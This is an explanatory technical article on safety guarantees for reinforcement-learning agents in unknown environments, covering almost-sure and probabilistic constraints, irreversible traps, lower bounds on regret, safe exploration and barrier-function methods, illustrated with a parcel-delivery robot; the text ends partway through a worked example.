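# Almost-sure safety guarantees for learning agents under unknown dynamics: what can and cannot be promised

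## What a safety guarantee for a learning agent says

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, observes the results and rewards, and adjusts its behaviour. The agent makes errors as it learns, and in a car or on a hospital ward a single error can kill. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning have therefore looked for algorithms that come with a theorem about the harm they can do. Such a theorem usually combines a limit on unsafe events with a claim that the agent will still earn nearly as much reward as some benchmark. Both parts rest on assumptions about a world that the agent does not yet know. The guarantees also vary between papers more than the shared terms "safe" and "near-optimal" suggest.

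### A robot and a staircase

For example, a robot might carry parcels from a depot to an office by one of three routes. The quickest takes 20 seconds but passes the top of a staircase, where the floor is smooth and the robot slips and falls with some probability p. The second crosses a courtyard and takes 40 seconds. It is perfectly safe, but the robot has no data about the ramp leading to the courtyard. The third follows a back corridor and takes 60 seconds, and the owner knows it is safe. A delivery in t seconds earns 100 − t points. A fall earns nothing, and the robot stays at the bottom of the stairs until somebody carries it back up.

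Researchers write such a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (where the robot is), a set of actions (where it can try to go), a reward for each state and action, and a table of transition probabilities, where P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. An episode is one complete run.

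The dynamics are unknown when the agent isn't given the transition probabilities and has to learn or bound them. Here the unknown probability is p. The unsafe event is whatever the specification forbids, which here is the fall. The support is the set of transitions with probability above zero. The fall is in the support even if p is one in a billion, and is outside it only if p is zero.

A trap is a state, or set of states, from which the agent can never recover the reward or safety it has lost. The foot of the stairs is a trap for the robot if nobody ever carries it back up. Much of the classical theory assumes that there are no traps. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that conventional algorithms depend on ergodicity, which means that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other under some policy. This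 assumption fails wherever a catastrophic action leaves the agent unable to recover on its own. If the agent can learn about a trap only by entering it, it can't learn about it in time to avoid it.

### Four strengths of promise

The strongest promise is that the agent is safe almost surely. Writing sₜ for the state at step t:

P(sₜ is unsafe for some t) = 0

The word "almost" allows exceptions that are conceivable but have total probability zero, such as a fair coin landing heads forever. If p is above zero, the robot can meet this guarantee only by staying away from the stairs.

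A promise with high probability admits a failure chance δ above zero, which the designer chooses in advance:

P(sₜ is unsafe for some t) ≤ δ

Control theorists call this a joint chance constraint, "joint" because it covers the whole run at once. If p = 0.001 and δ = 0.01 for each delivery, the robot may pass the stairs every time.

An expected-cost constraint limits an average. Let cₜ ≥ 0 be the cost of the harm at step t, and let γ be a discount factor, a number at or just below 1 that makes later costs count for less:

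E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ ξ

An MDP with such a constraint is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), though some authors use that name for an MDP with any kind of safety constraint. Wachi and colleagues rank the expected-cost version among the most popular formulations. They attribute its popularity to the cost having the same mathematical form as the reward, which lets an algorithm subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and then use ordinary methods.

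The remaining promise is a budget of damage. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, set Dₜ = 1 if step t does damage and Dₜ = 0 if it does not, and require

P(D₁ + D₂ + … ≤ Δ) = 1

so that no run, outside a set of probability zero, ever does more than Δ units of damage. With Δ = 0 this is almost-sure safety again.

The difference between these promises depends partly on time, so δ means little unless the period it covers is known. If the chance of failure is 0.001 per episode, the chance of at least one failure over 1,000 independent episodes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Holding that total to 1% requires a chance per episode of about 0.00001. Over an endless series of independent episodes, any fixed chance above zero leads to a failure almost surely.

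A limit on average cost also doesn't distinguish rare catastrophes from frequent minor damage. If a catastrophe has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, a limit of 0.01 on the average cost per episode permits one catastrophe in every 100 episodes. A robot that scrapes the wall on each delivery meets the same limit if each scrape has a cost of 0.01. Discounting can weaken the guarantee further. With γ = 0.99, a catastrophe at step 500 counts for less than 1% of its full cost.

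Castellano and colleagues illustrate the difference between limiting damage on every run and limiting expected damage with a toy problem. The agent may go left, earning one point and doing one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. Under a budget of five units per run, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so it does exactly five units of damage every time. Under an expected-damage limit of five, their comparison policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. That probability implies that about a third of its episodes exceed five units and roughly one in 38 reaches twenty, although the average is five. The example also shows that keeping to a budget requires memory of past damage. If a policy depends only on the current state, it can respect the budget only by always going right. Castellano and colleagues therefore add the remaining budget to the state.

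The chance of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps, so an undiscounted limit of δ on the expected number guarantees safety with probability at least 1 − δ. But safety with that probability does not guarantee that the expected number is at most δ. For example, a robot that strays into a forbidden zone in one run out of 100, and then stays there for 50 steps, has a 0.01 chance of failure but an expected 0.5 unsafe steps per run. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats the two formulations as not equivalent, though a suitable expected-cost constraint can imply the probabilistic one.

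An expected-cost constraint with a limit of zero is equivalent to an almost-sure constraint. Let C be a total cost that is never negative and has expectation zero. For any x > 0, Markov's inequality gives P(C ≥ x) ≤ E[C]/x = 0, so C is zero almost surely. Whether the constraint holds depends only on the support of the transition distribution, because a harmful transition with any probability above zero violates the constraint, and it is seldom possible to determine from data whether a probability is zero or very small.

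### Where the probability comes from

When a theorem holds "with probability 0.99", the remaining 0.01 may refer to chance in the world. The wheels slip on some deliveries but not others, even if the agent knows p exactly.

The probability in a safety guarantee may refer to luck in the data. Suppose a robot's owner watches it pass the top of the stairs 1,000 times, sees no slip and declares the floor safe. If the chance of a slip is 0.001 per passage, the owner had about a 37% chance of seeing none. A theorem that holds with probability 1 − δ over the data limits the chance of such an error to δ. If the error does occur, it can affect every later episode, because the agent may keep using a dangerous route.

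In a Bayesian analysis, the probability also reflects the prior, the distribution over possible worlds that the designer specifies before the data arrive. The guarantee then averages over possible floors, weighted by how plausible the designer thought each one was. If the prior assigns no weight to floors like the real one, the guarantee gives the owner no information about the real floor.

Published results often mix different kinds of guarantee. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) poses a problem in which the agent must satisfy a safety limit at every step with probability one, even during training, but its algorithm, MASE, is guaranteed to do so only with high probability. MASE estimates the safety cost of each action with an error bar, and the agent takes only actions whose error bar lies entirely below the limit. If it foresees that no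 such action will be available, it makes an emergency stop and starts again from the initial state. The paper assumes that this stop always works, that the best policy keeps some margin from the limit, and that all the error bars simultaneously contain the true costs with probability at least 1 − δ. Under these assumptions, the agent stays within the safety limit at every step with probability at least 1 − δ.

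In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) aim to keep every state up to a fixed horizon safe with probability at least 1 − δ, arguing that "guaranteeing perfect safety is impractical" when the dynamics are unknown. They train a neural network to predict the next state, measure its errors on held-out data, and turn those errors into intervals by conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs no particular model of the world. Then they check whether any sequence of states within the intervals reaches an unsafe state. Standard conformal prediction still requires the held-out and new errors to be exchangeable, which roughly means that their order carries no information. The result depends on randomness in both the environment and the data.

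### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

A guarantee may cover every action the agent takes while it learns, or only the policy it ends with. Wachi and colleagues mark the two separately in their table of algorithms. Constrained policy optimization, one of the best-known algorithms for CMDPs, has no theoretical safety guarantee of either kind in the table. Several other methods for cumulative costs have a guarantee only after convergence. Guarantees during training are typical of methods that limit the harm at each step, because an agent can check such a limit before it acts.

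An agent may have to cause damage before it can be certain that its final policy is safe. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021), the agent learns to avoid unsafe actions with probability one, but it starts without knowing which actions are unsafe, so unsafe events during training are unavoidable. The paper bounds the expected number of times the agent uses an unsafe action. The robot would learn about the stairs by falling and then always avoid them, so whether this guarantee is acceptable depends on the damage a fall does.

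Guarantees of safety throughout learning also vary in strength. Bossens and Bishop (2023), in *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (e4)*, prove that their algorithm satisfies its constraints throughout learning and finds a near-optimal policy in polynomial time. But these are CMDP constraints, which set long-term limits on cost that individual runs can exceed. An agent can avoid any danger during training by learning from existing records or a simulator, but all the risk then comes when it is first used.

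### Near-optimal compared with what

The performance half of a guarantee usually states that the learned policy is ε-suboptimal. Writing R(π) for the expected reward of a policy π:

R(π) ≥ R(benchmark) − ε

The meaning of a safety guarantee depends on the benchmark. Suppose the robot settles on the back corridor and earns 40 points per delivery, p = 0.001, and someone carries the robot back up after a fall.

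- Against the best policy of all, which takes the stairs and earns about 80, it loses nearly 40 points.
- Against the best policy that is safe almost surely, the courtyard route at 60, it loses 20.
- Against the best policy reachable from a known safe start, it loses nothing. The courtyard lies behind a ramp that the robot has no grounds to call safe, so the corridor is the best route it can justify.
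- Against a mentor, a person or system that the agent can ask which action to take, the loss depends on the mentor. A porter who averages 50 points leaves it 10 short.

The same behaviour is therefore optimal or badly suboptimal depending on a phrase that an abstract may leave out. The benchmark also depends on the safety promise, so relaxing the definition of safety can leave an agent further behind it. If the owner accepts a 0.01 chance of a fall per delivery, the stair route counts as safe, and the best safe policy then earns about 80.

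Regret is the total reward lost over a given period compared with a stated benchmark policy. Over 1,000 deliveries by the corridor, regret against the courtyard route is 20,000 points. Regret measures safety only if the reward already penalizes harm correctly. For example, in the multi-armed bandit, a learning problem with a single state and several actions or "arms", regret inevitably grows without bound, but Castellano and colleagues show that the expected number of pulls of unsafe arms can stay finite.

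### An ε of reward and an ε of violation

Some theorems also use the same ε as the amount by which the policy may violate its constraint. For the robot, losing ε of reward means a slower delivery, while violating the constraint by ε means more falls than the owner agreed to. If the limit is an average of 0.01 falls per delivery, a tolerance of 0.01 allows an average of 0.02.

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out how much data separates the two promises. Their learner has a simulator, which returns a sample of the next state for any state and action, and they count the queries. They write the constraint as a floor: the policy must earn at least b of a second reward C(π), which could measure distance kept from the stairs. Let R* be the reward of the best policy that respects the floor. Relaxed feasibility requires

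R(π) ≥ R* − ε and C(π) ≥ b − ε

and strict feasibility requires

R(π) ≥ R* − ε and C(π) ≥ b

For S states, A actions and discount factor γ, leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of queries that suffice are:

| Promise | Queries |
|---|---|
| Relaxed feasibility | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) |
| Strict feasibility | SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) |

The relaxed figure equals the best possible one for an MDP without any constraint, so adding a constraint that the agent may slightly break requires no extra data. For the strict case, a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do substantially better on the hardest problems. The Slater constant ζ is the slack in the constraint, meaning the highest C(π) that any policy can reach, minus b. It can be at most 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the strict guarantee needs about (100/ζ)² times as many queries as the relaxed one, which is 100 times as many when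 ζ = 10 and 10,000 times as many when ζ = 1.

The learner needs extra samples because it has only an estimate of C(π). To be sure of meeting the real floor, it must aim for a higher one, and raising the floor by x can reduce reward in proportion to x/((1 − γ)ζ). To keep that loss below ε, x must be no larger than about ε(1 − γ)ζ. The error in the learner's estimates must be equally small, and the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of that error.

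A two-armed bandit in the paper's appendix illustrates this. One arm gives a reward of 100 (taking γ = 0.99) but lies ζ below the floor, while the other gives no reward and lies ζ above it. The best policy plays each arm half the time and earns 50. Suppose the learner underestimates the safer arm's constraint value by 0.1. If ζ = 1, it must play that arm about 53% of the time and still earns about 47. If ζ = 0.1, it must always play the safer arm and earns nothing.

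Later work finds the same pattern in other settings. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) replaces the simulator with real episodes of length H, and gives a sample complexity of SAH³/ε² for the relaxed promise and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for the strict one. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) covers an agent that maximises its long-run average reward. The strict version again tightens the constraint and needs samples in proportion to 1/(ε²ζ²).

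Even the strict guarantee of Vaswani and colleagues holds only with high probability over the samples, and its floor applies only to an expected value. In the bandit, the best strictly feasible policy plays the arm below the floor half the time. Setting the permitted expected cost to zero is not enough to reach almost-sure safety. No policy can have a cost below zero, so the slack ζ is then zero, and the number of samples in the strict bound grows without limit as ζ approaches zero. A guarantee of no unsafe events needs a further assumption about the world, for example about its support or about where the agent is already safe.

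## An unknown world with an irreversible mistake

A world with a single decision shows why a safety guarantee needs a further assumption. An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it has no information about which is which. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. A delivery robot faces this problem when it must choose between two unmarked doors, one leading to the office and the other to an open lift shaft.

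Let Heaven pay 1 point per step and Hell 0, over T steps. In world A, action 1 leads to Heaven. In world B, action 1 leads to Hell. The agent has observed nothing when it chooses, so it takes action 1 with the same probability q in both worlds. Its expected regret is

- (1 − q)T in world A
- qT in world B

The expected regrets in the two worlds add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. A coin flip (q = 1/2) gives exactly T/2 in both worlds, which is the lowest worst-case expected regret any agent can achieve. The chance of ending in Hell is 1 − q in world A and q in world B, so no agent can guarantee a failure chance below 1/2 in both. A better algorithm wouldn't help, because the agent gets its first informative observation only after it has made the irreversible choice.

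Learning theorists usually ask for sublinear regret, which means that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as T grows. Here it stays at half a point however long the agent runs. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) reaches the same conclusion with a variant in which the good action keeps the agent where it is and the bad one moves it into a trap. Both versions have only two possible worlds, so the difficulty doesn't come from having too many possibilities. A designer who puts a prior weight of 0.99 on world A can reduce the average regret to 0.01T, but the agent loses everything if the real world is B.

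### Adding a harmless action

Suppose the robot may also wait in the corridor. Waiting earns r points per step, with r between 0 and 1, and gives no information about the doors. A robot that waits forever never enters Hell in either world, so it is safe almost surely, including during learning.

Near-optimal performance is still out of reach. Let q₁ be the probability that the first door the robot tries, if it tries any, is door 1. This probability is the same in both worlds, since waiting reveals nothing. If the robot guarantees a failure chance of at most δ in both worlds, then q₁ ≤ δ, because door 1 leads to Hell in world B. In world A the same door leads to Heaven, so there the robot misses Heaven with probability at least 1 − δ. Whenever it misses Heaven it loses at least 1 − r per step, and therefore

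regret in world A ≥ (1 − δ)(1 − r)T

By symmetry, the same bound holds in world B. With r = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the robot loses at least 495 points in expectation. In world A, going through door 1 carries no risk, so the best safe policy earns the full 1,000 points, but waiting is the best policy the robot can justify.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) proves a similar result for a bandit with an "abstain" option. In each round the agent sees an input and either abstains, which earns 0, or commits to an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. An input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. Suppose the agent acts for T rounds and every input lies at distance T. Two reward functions are then consistent with what the agent knows. Under one, committing always earns 1. Under the other, it earns 1 − LT, where L is a constant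 that limits how fast the reward can change with distance. If a coin flip decides which one is real, an agent that never commits has an average regret of T/2, and an agent that commits even once has an average regret of at least (LT − 1)/2. Regret therefore grows at least in proportion to T in both cases.

Liaw and Plaut recover sublinear regret by assuming more about the world. The inputs must be independent draws from a fixed distribution, committing must be beneficial at the origin, and similar inputs must give similar rewards. The agent can then use its experience with familiar inputs to bound how bad committing could be on a slightly less familiar one before trying it. Their algorithm commits only inside a trusted region around the origin. The regret bound worsens exponentially with the input's dimension, so it is most useful when the dimension is low.

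### Agents that must try everything

Heaven or Hell ends after one choice. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider an agent that acts indefinitely in a much larger class of environments. The probabilities of the next observation and reward can depend on the entire history and the latest action. The only restriction is that a computer could calculate these probabilities to any desired precision. The environment doesn't have to be an MDP, and it never restarts.

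Their theorem concerns agents with a guarantee called asymptotic optimality, which Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, introduced. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value V(π, h) of a policy π after a history h is the discounted reward it can expect from then on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. V*(h) is the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same history. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

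V*(h) − V(π, h) → 0 with probability one

as the history grows longer. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap, averaged over the agent's lifetime, goes to zero. A weakly optimal agent may go on making serious errors forever, as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, at least for computable discount functions. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) constructs a randomised policy that is, called Inq, provided the agent doesn't become more and more farsighted over time. The 2020 theorem therefore applies to agents that exist, at least in theory. Randomness helps because the probability of exploring can fall to zero while exploration never stops. For example, an agent that explores with probability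 1/t at step t still explores infinitely often.

The theorem also assumes that the true environment satisfies a condition called No Heaven, under which the agent's value never approaches 1, which would mean near-maximal reward for the rest of time. The condition still allows occasional maximal rewards, even infinitely many. Cohen and colleagues prove that for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent in such an environment, every event E either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability one.

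E is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring, and following a fixed computable policy for k steps from that situation would cause E with probability at least ε, for some fixed ε above zero. Otherwise, E has become inaccessible. The paper's title comes from taking E to be the agent's destruction. Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated if its destruction becomes inaccessible.

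The main step of the proof shows that the agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose the agent has pressed a red button seven times, gained little, and never presses it again although it keeps passing it. A second world could behave exactly like the true one until the eighth press and give maximal reward forever after that. This world is computable, so the guarantee must hold there too. But the agent never presses the button an eighth time, so its experience is the same in both worlds. In the second world, the best available value is 1 each time the agent passes the button, but the No Heaven assumption keeps the agent's own value below 1. The gap between these values never closes, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality. The same argument works for any finite number of presses, and induction extends it from a single action to any computable policy that takes m steps.

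If each attempt causes E with probability at least ε, the chance that E has not happened after n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 37% after 1,000 attempts and about 0.005% after 10,000. The number of attempts has no limit, so the chance goes to zero.

The proof requires the No Heaven assumption because an agent that already earns nearly the maximum forever has nothing to gain from another press. Cohen and colleagues add that the asymptotically optimal agents designed so far try everything even without it. For weakly optimal agents, they prove a slightly weaker result, in which E either happens or stops being accessible in any situation that takes up a lasting share of the agent's time.

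### Why a trapped agent counts as optimal

Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best policy from its current history. The delivery robot is at the foot of the stairs with nobody to carry it back up. It earns nothing, but no other policy would earn anything from there either, so the gap is zero and the robot counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter noted this consequence when they introduced the definition. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a thesis on general environments, also gives the example of an agent that becomes asymptotically optimal by jumping into a trap.

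In Heaven or Hell, every policy is asymptotically optimal, because all actions are equivalent after the first step. Yet every policy also has an expected regret of at least T/2 in one of the two worlds, because regret compares the agent with the best policy from the start. Asymptotic optimality is therefore a much weaker guarantee than sublinear regret. Cohen and colleagues think this makes the theorem more substantial, since even an agent that meets only the weaker standard ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

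### How far the theorem reaches

The proof depends on the breadth of the environment class. The guarantee has to cover a world in which the eighth press of the button brings maximal reward forever, however far-fetched that world is. If a designer can rule such worlds out, the argument no longer applies. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) describes an agent given a finite list of deterministic environments, one of which is the true one. The agent acts on whichever remaining candidate offers the most reward and drops that candidate if an observation contradicts it. Because the list is finite, the agent eventually stops testing. A narrower class can therefore remove the need to explore forever, but a single test may still be fatal, as in Kosoy's example, where the list has two entries.

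Cohen and colleagues write that their results apply to any agent that "cannot exclude a priori any computable environment". Their own discussion shows that this is too broad if it refers to the agent's beliefs. AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent, gives some prior weight to every computable environment, yet it is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. They illustrate this with a simpler Bayesian agent that has a discount factor of 0.9 and two actions. The first action always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent's prior puts a probability of 1/2 on it always giving 0. At the first step, trying the second action has the higher expected value, 0.5875 against 0.5. If the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets 0, the probability that it always gives 0 rises to 102/103. The expected value of another attempt is then at most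 about 0.46, so the agent stops trying it.

This agent doesn't have to try everything, but it never discovers a payoff that starts at step 200. It also isn't guaranteed to stop before it does something fatal, since that depends on its prior. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) reports that a sufficiently bad prior can make a Bayesian agent follow almost any bad policy that yields some reward.

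"Incapacitated" also covers agents that can still do their jobs. If the owner puts a locked gate in front of the stairs, the robot's fall becomes inaccessible, but the robot delivers parcels as well as before. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it cannot destroy itself. They argue that the word fits an advanced agent in the real world, where losing every means of self-destruction implies a large loss of general ability. That is plausible for destruction in the broad sense, but it is a claim about the real world and not part of the proof. For a narrower event, such as a fall down one staircase, the owner may want the event to be inaccessible.

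The theorem also gives no time limit. The agent is eventually destroyed or incapacitated, but if it explores rarely enough, it might run for a very long time first. In a small experiment in the same paper, Cohen and colleagues showed the danger on a shorter timescale. They put three asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq, in a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 0.2 probability of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The agents explored until they fell into a trap. These were simplified versions that planned only six steps ahead, so the experiment illustrates the problem but doesn't test the theorem.

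Prior knowledge can change the result, because an agent that knows which door leads to the lift shaft doesn't need to open it to find out. Kosoy argues that no agent can overcome the problem of traps without some of this knowledge, and that people have it for any task a person can do. The difficulty is getting this knowledge into the algorithm. Kosoy's algorithm delegates doubtful actions to a human advisor, and Cohen and colleagues' agent Mentee leaves exploration to a mentor.

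### Assuming that every error is recoverable

Most of the theory rules out traps by assuming that the MDP is ergodic, or "communicating" as many authors call it, so that even the lift shaft has a way out. If the way back takes D steps, the robot loses roughly D points once for opening the wrong door, however large T is. Regret can therefore be sublinear even if an algorithm tries every action.

The same idea appears in a more general form in Leike and colleagues' study of Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a possible world at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that world for a while, and then draws again. The agent's value approaches the optimum on average in any countable class of environments that includes the true one, but their proof of sublinear regret assumes that the environment is recoverable.

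Without recoverability, even an agent that knows its world perfectly can have linear regret. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) attributes this to discounting. An optimal policy can enter a trap if the harm lies far enough in the future. For example, let γ = 0.9 and suppose the agent can take 1 point now and nothing afterwards, or 0.05 points per step forever. The second option has a discounted value of 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5, so the optimal discounted policy takes the single point. Over T steps, it earns 0.05T − 1 points less than the second option would have, so its regret grows linearly with T.

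The other common assumption is that the world resets periodically, so each episode starts from the initial state however badly the last one ended. Kosoy distinguishes this from a version in which the world doesn't reset, but regret is defined by taking the mistakes of earlier episodes as given. Under that definition, an agent can fall into a trap and still have sublinear regret. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed for low regret in sufficiently general classes eventually enter every trap they encounter.

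Whether these assumptions are reasonable depends on what the agent can damage. The owner can reset the delivery robot by carrying it back upstairs, but nobody can undo the harm to a passer-by whom the robot has knocked down the stairs. Cohen and colleagues compare ergodicity with the assumption that noise is Gaussian. An algorithm built for Gaussian noise often performs only slightly worse when the noise is different, but one built for an ergodic world can fail catastrophically in a world with traps, because it doesn't account for errors it can't undo.

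### Taking only actions that allow a return

Instead of assuming that the agent can always get back, a designer can require it to stay where it probably can. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, start from a belief, meaning a probability distribution over possible dynamics. The agent leaves a home state and explores until a recall at a random time. Its exploration policy is safe if there is a return policy for which

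P(the agent gets home after the recall) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability covers randomness in the world, the time of the recall and uncertainty about the dynamics. The paper uses δ for the probability of success, so δ = 0.98 means a failure probability of at most 0.02. Moldovan and Abbeel consider an almost-sure version too restrictive for most environments, since there is nearly always some very unlikely sequence of events that could break the system.

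The definition requires one return policy that works across the whole belief. Suppose the robot knows that one of two corridors leads home and the other ends in a trap, but not which is which. Leaving home is then a gamble, even though a way home exists in every possible world. Averaging the possible worlds doesn't solve the problem. If a door is either always open or always locked, with equal probability, then in the average model it opens on half of all attempts. The robot always gets through eventually in that model, but in reality it has a 50% chance of never getting through.

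Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a policy meets the requirement is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. They do this by turning 3SAT, a standard logic problem, into a map. In 3SAT, the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. On the map, a passage is open only if its variable has the right truth value, and the agent considers all assignments equally likely. The agent has some chance of getting home exactly when the 3SAT problem has a solution.

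Their algorithm therefore uses a stricter test that is easier to compute. It plans with the average model but subtracts a penalty for uncertain moves. In their terrain problems, a move that works with probability u under the belief has a penalty of 2u(1 − u), which is zero for a certain move and 0.5 for an even chance. The resulting estimate never exceeds the agent's true chance of getting home under its belief, so any plan that passes is safe by the original definition. Some safe plans fail the test because it can overestimate the risk. In one grid example, the algorithm estimated the chance of failure at twice its actual value.

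Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method in a simulation based on terrain data for a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter a crater and be unable to leave. It could also estimate the height of distant ground. The table shows how much the rover learned about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured as a reduction in entropy (a measure of uncertainty), and the planning time for each step.

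| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The rover without a safety requirement learned least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that had to meet the 0.98 level only in the average model did equally badly. Caution improved performance here because a trapped rover can't explore further. In Heaven or Hell, where neither action allows a return, the same rule would keep the agent at home in both worlds, so it would never reach Heaven.

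The rover's model assumed that the heights of different squares were independent and normally distributed, and the calculated chance of return does not account for hazards outside the model, such as loose sand. The algorithm also makes a new plan after every step, with the rover's current position as the new home, so the 0.98 level applies to each plan and not to the whole run of 15,000 steps. A level of 1, meaning guaranteed return, was impossible on the Martian terrain because a normal distribution gives every uncertain slope some chance of being too steep to climb.

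## Learning which actions carry no risk at all

Every uncertain slope on the Martian terrain carried some risk, but many machines have some actions that carry none, at least in a reasonable model. For example, a robot can turn on the spot in an empty room. Castellano and colleagues designed a method that finds every such action by trial and error. They argue this is easier than finding the best action, because a single unsafe event proves an action unsafe, whereas an agent has to average many trials to compare rewards.

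Since the agent causes unsafe events as it learns, the method promises safety only for the actions that remain at the end.

### Discarding an action at its first damage

The simplest case is a bandit with K arms. After each pull, the agent observes the damage signal D, which is 1 for damage and 0 otherwise. Arm a does damage with an unknown probability μₐ and counts as safe only if μₐ = 0. The agent starts with all K arms on a list of candidates. In each round it pulls an arm from the list and permanently removes that arm if D = 1.

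A safe arm never does damage, so it stays on the list. An unsafe arm leaves the list after 1/μₐ pulls on average, just as a die takes six throws on average to show its first six. Castellano and colleagues call the number of times the agent pulls an unsafe arm its exposure, and they count every such pull whether or not it does damage. In expectation,

exposure ≤ sum of 1/μₐ over the unsafe arms

Suppose the delivery robot has ten routes, and three of them cause a fall with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001 per trip. Its expected exposure is at most 2 + 10 + 1,000 = 1,012 trips. The robot falls at most three times, because it drops each route after the first fall. Nearly all of the exposure comes from the least dangerous route, where the first fall takes about 1,000 trips on average.

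The search takes longer than the exposure suggests, because the robot also spends trips on safe routes. If it picks at random from its list, M arms are unsafe, and each of these has a damage probability of at least μ_low, the expected number of rounds until it has found them all is at most

(1/μ_low) × (K/M + (K − 1)/(M − 1) + … + (K − M + 1)/1)

For the ten routes, this is about 15,800 trips. The guarantee holds only if the robot keeps trying every route on the list. If it settles on the fastest route after a week, it may never identify the third dangerous one.

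Some owners can accept a low rate of damage, such as scraping the wall on 10% of trips. A single scrape then doesn't show that an arm exceeds the limit, so the agent runs a sequential probability ratio test on each arm. After every pull, it compares how likely the arm's record is under two rates, such as the 10% limit and a lower rate of 5%. It discards the arm once the record is 20 times as likely under the higher rate. With probability one, the test eventually removes every arm above the limit. It removes an arm at or below 5% with probability at most 1/20. An arm just above the limit lasts roughly 150 pulls on average. The test may also discard an arm between 5% and 10%, which is within the limit. Moving the two rates further apart speeds up the test but puts more acceptable arms at risk of removal.

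### Danger that lies several steps ahead

In an MDP, an action can do no damage itself and still lead to a state where damage is hard to avoid. Castellano and colleagues handle this by adding a term to the reward at each step:

γᵗRₜ₊₁ + log(1 − Dₜ₊₁)

The logarithm is 0 for a step without damage and −∞ for a step with damage. If a policy has any chance of doing damage, its expected total is −∞, whatever its reward. Maximising this total is therefore equivalent to maximising the reward among policies that are safe almost surely.

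The barrier function B*(s, a) uses only the logarithmic terms. It is 0 if the agent can take action a in state s and then follow some policy that, with probability one, never does damage, and −∞ otherwise. A policy is almost surely safe if it never picks an action with B* = −∞ and the agent starts in a state with at least one safe action.

Castellano and colleagues prove a separation principle for the value Q(s, a) of an action, which includes both terms:

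Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + B(s, a)

The equation holds because the value is already −∞ wherever the barrier is −∞, and the barrier is zero everywhere else. It lets the agent learn the barrier from the damage signal, without using the rewards. If the owner later moves the delivery point to another office, the robot needs to learn new reward values but can keep its barrier, as long as the building and the definition of damage stay the same. *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) had already used this idea to add a barrier to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience.

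The agent starts with B = 0 everywhere. Each time it takes action a in state s, arrives in state s′ and observes damage d, it makes the update

B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − d) + max over a′ of B(s′, a′)

The agent marks the pair (s, a) as −∞ if the step did damage, or if it has already marked every action in the next state. For example, suppose the robot can go north from the hall to a landing, or south to the office. The landing is so slippery that the robot falls with probability 0.1 whether it goes forward or back.

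1. The robot goes forward from the landing and falls, so it marks "landing, forward".
2. On a later visit it goes back from the landing and falls, so it marks "landing, back".
3. The next time it goes north from the hall, it arrives at a landing with no unmarked action, so it marks "hall, north" without another fall.

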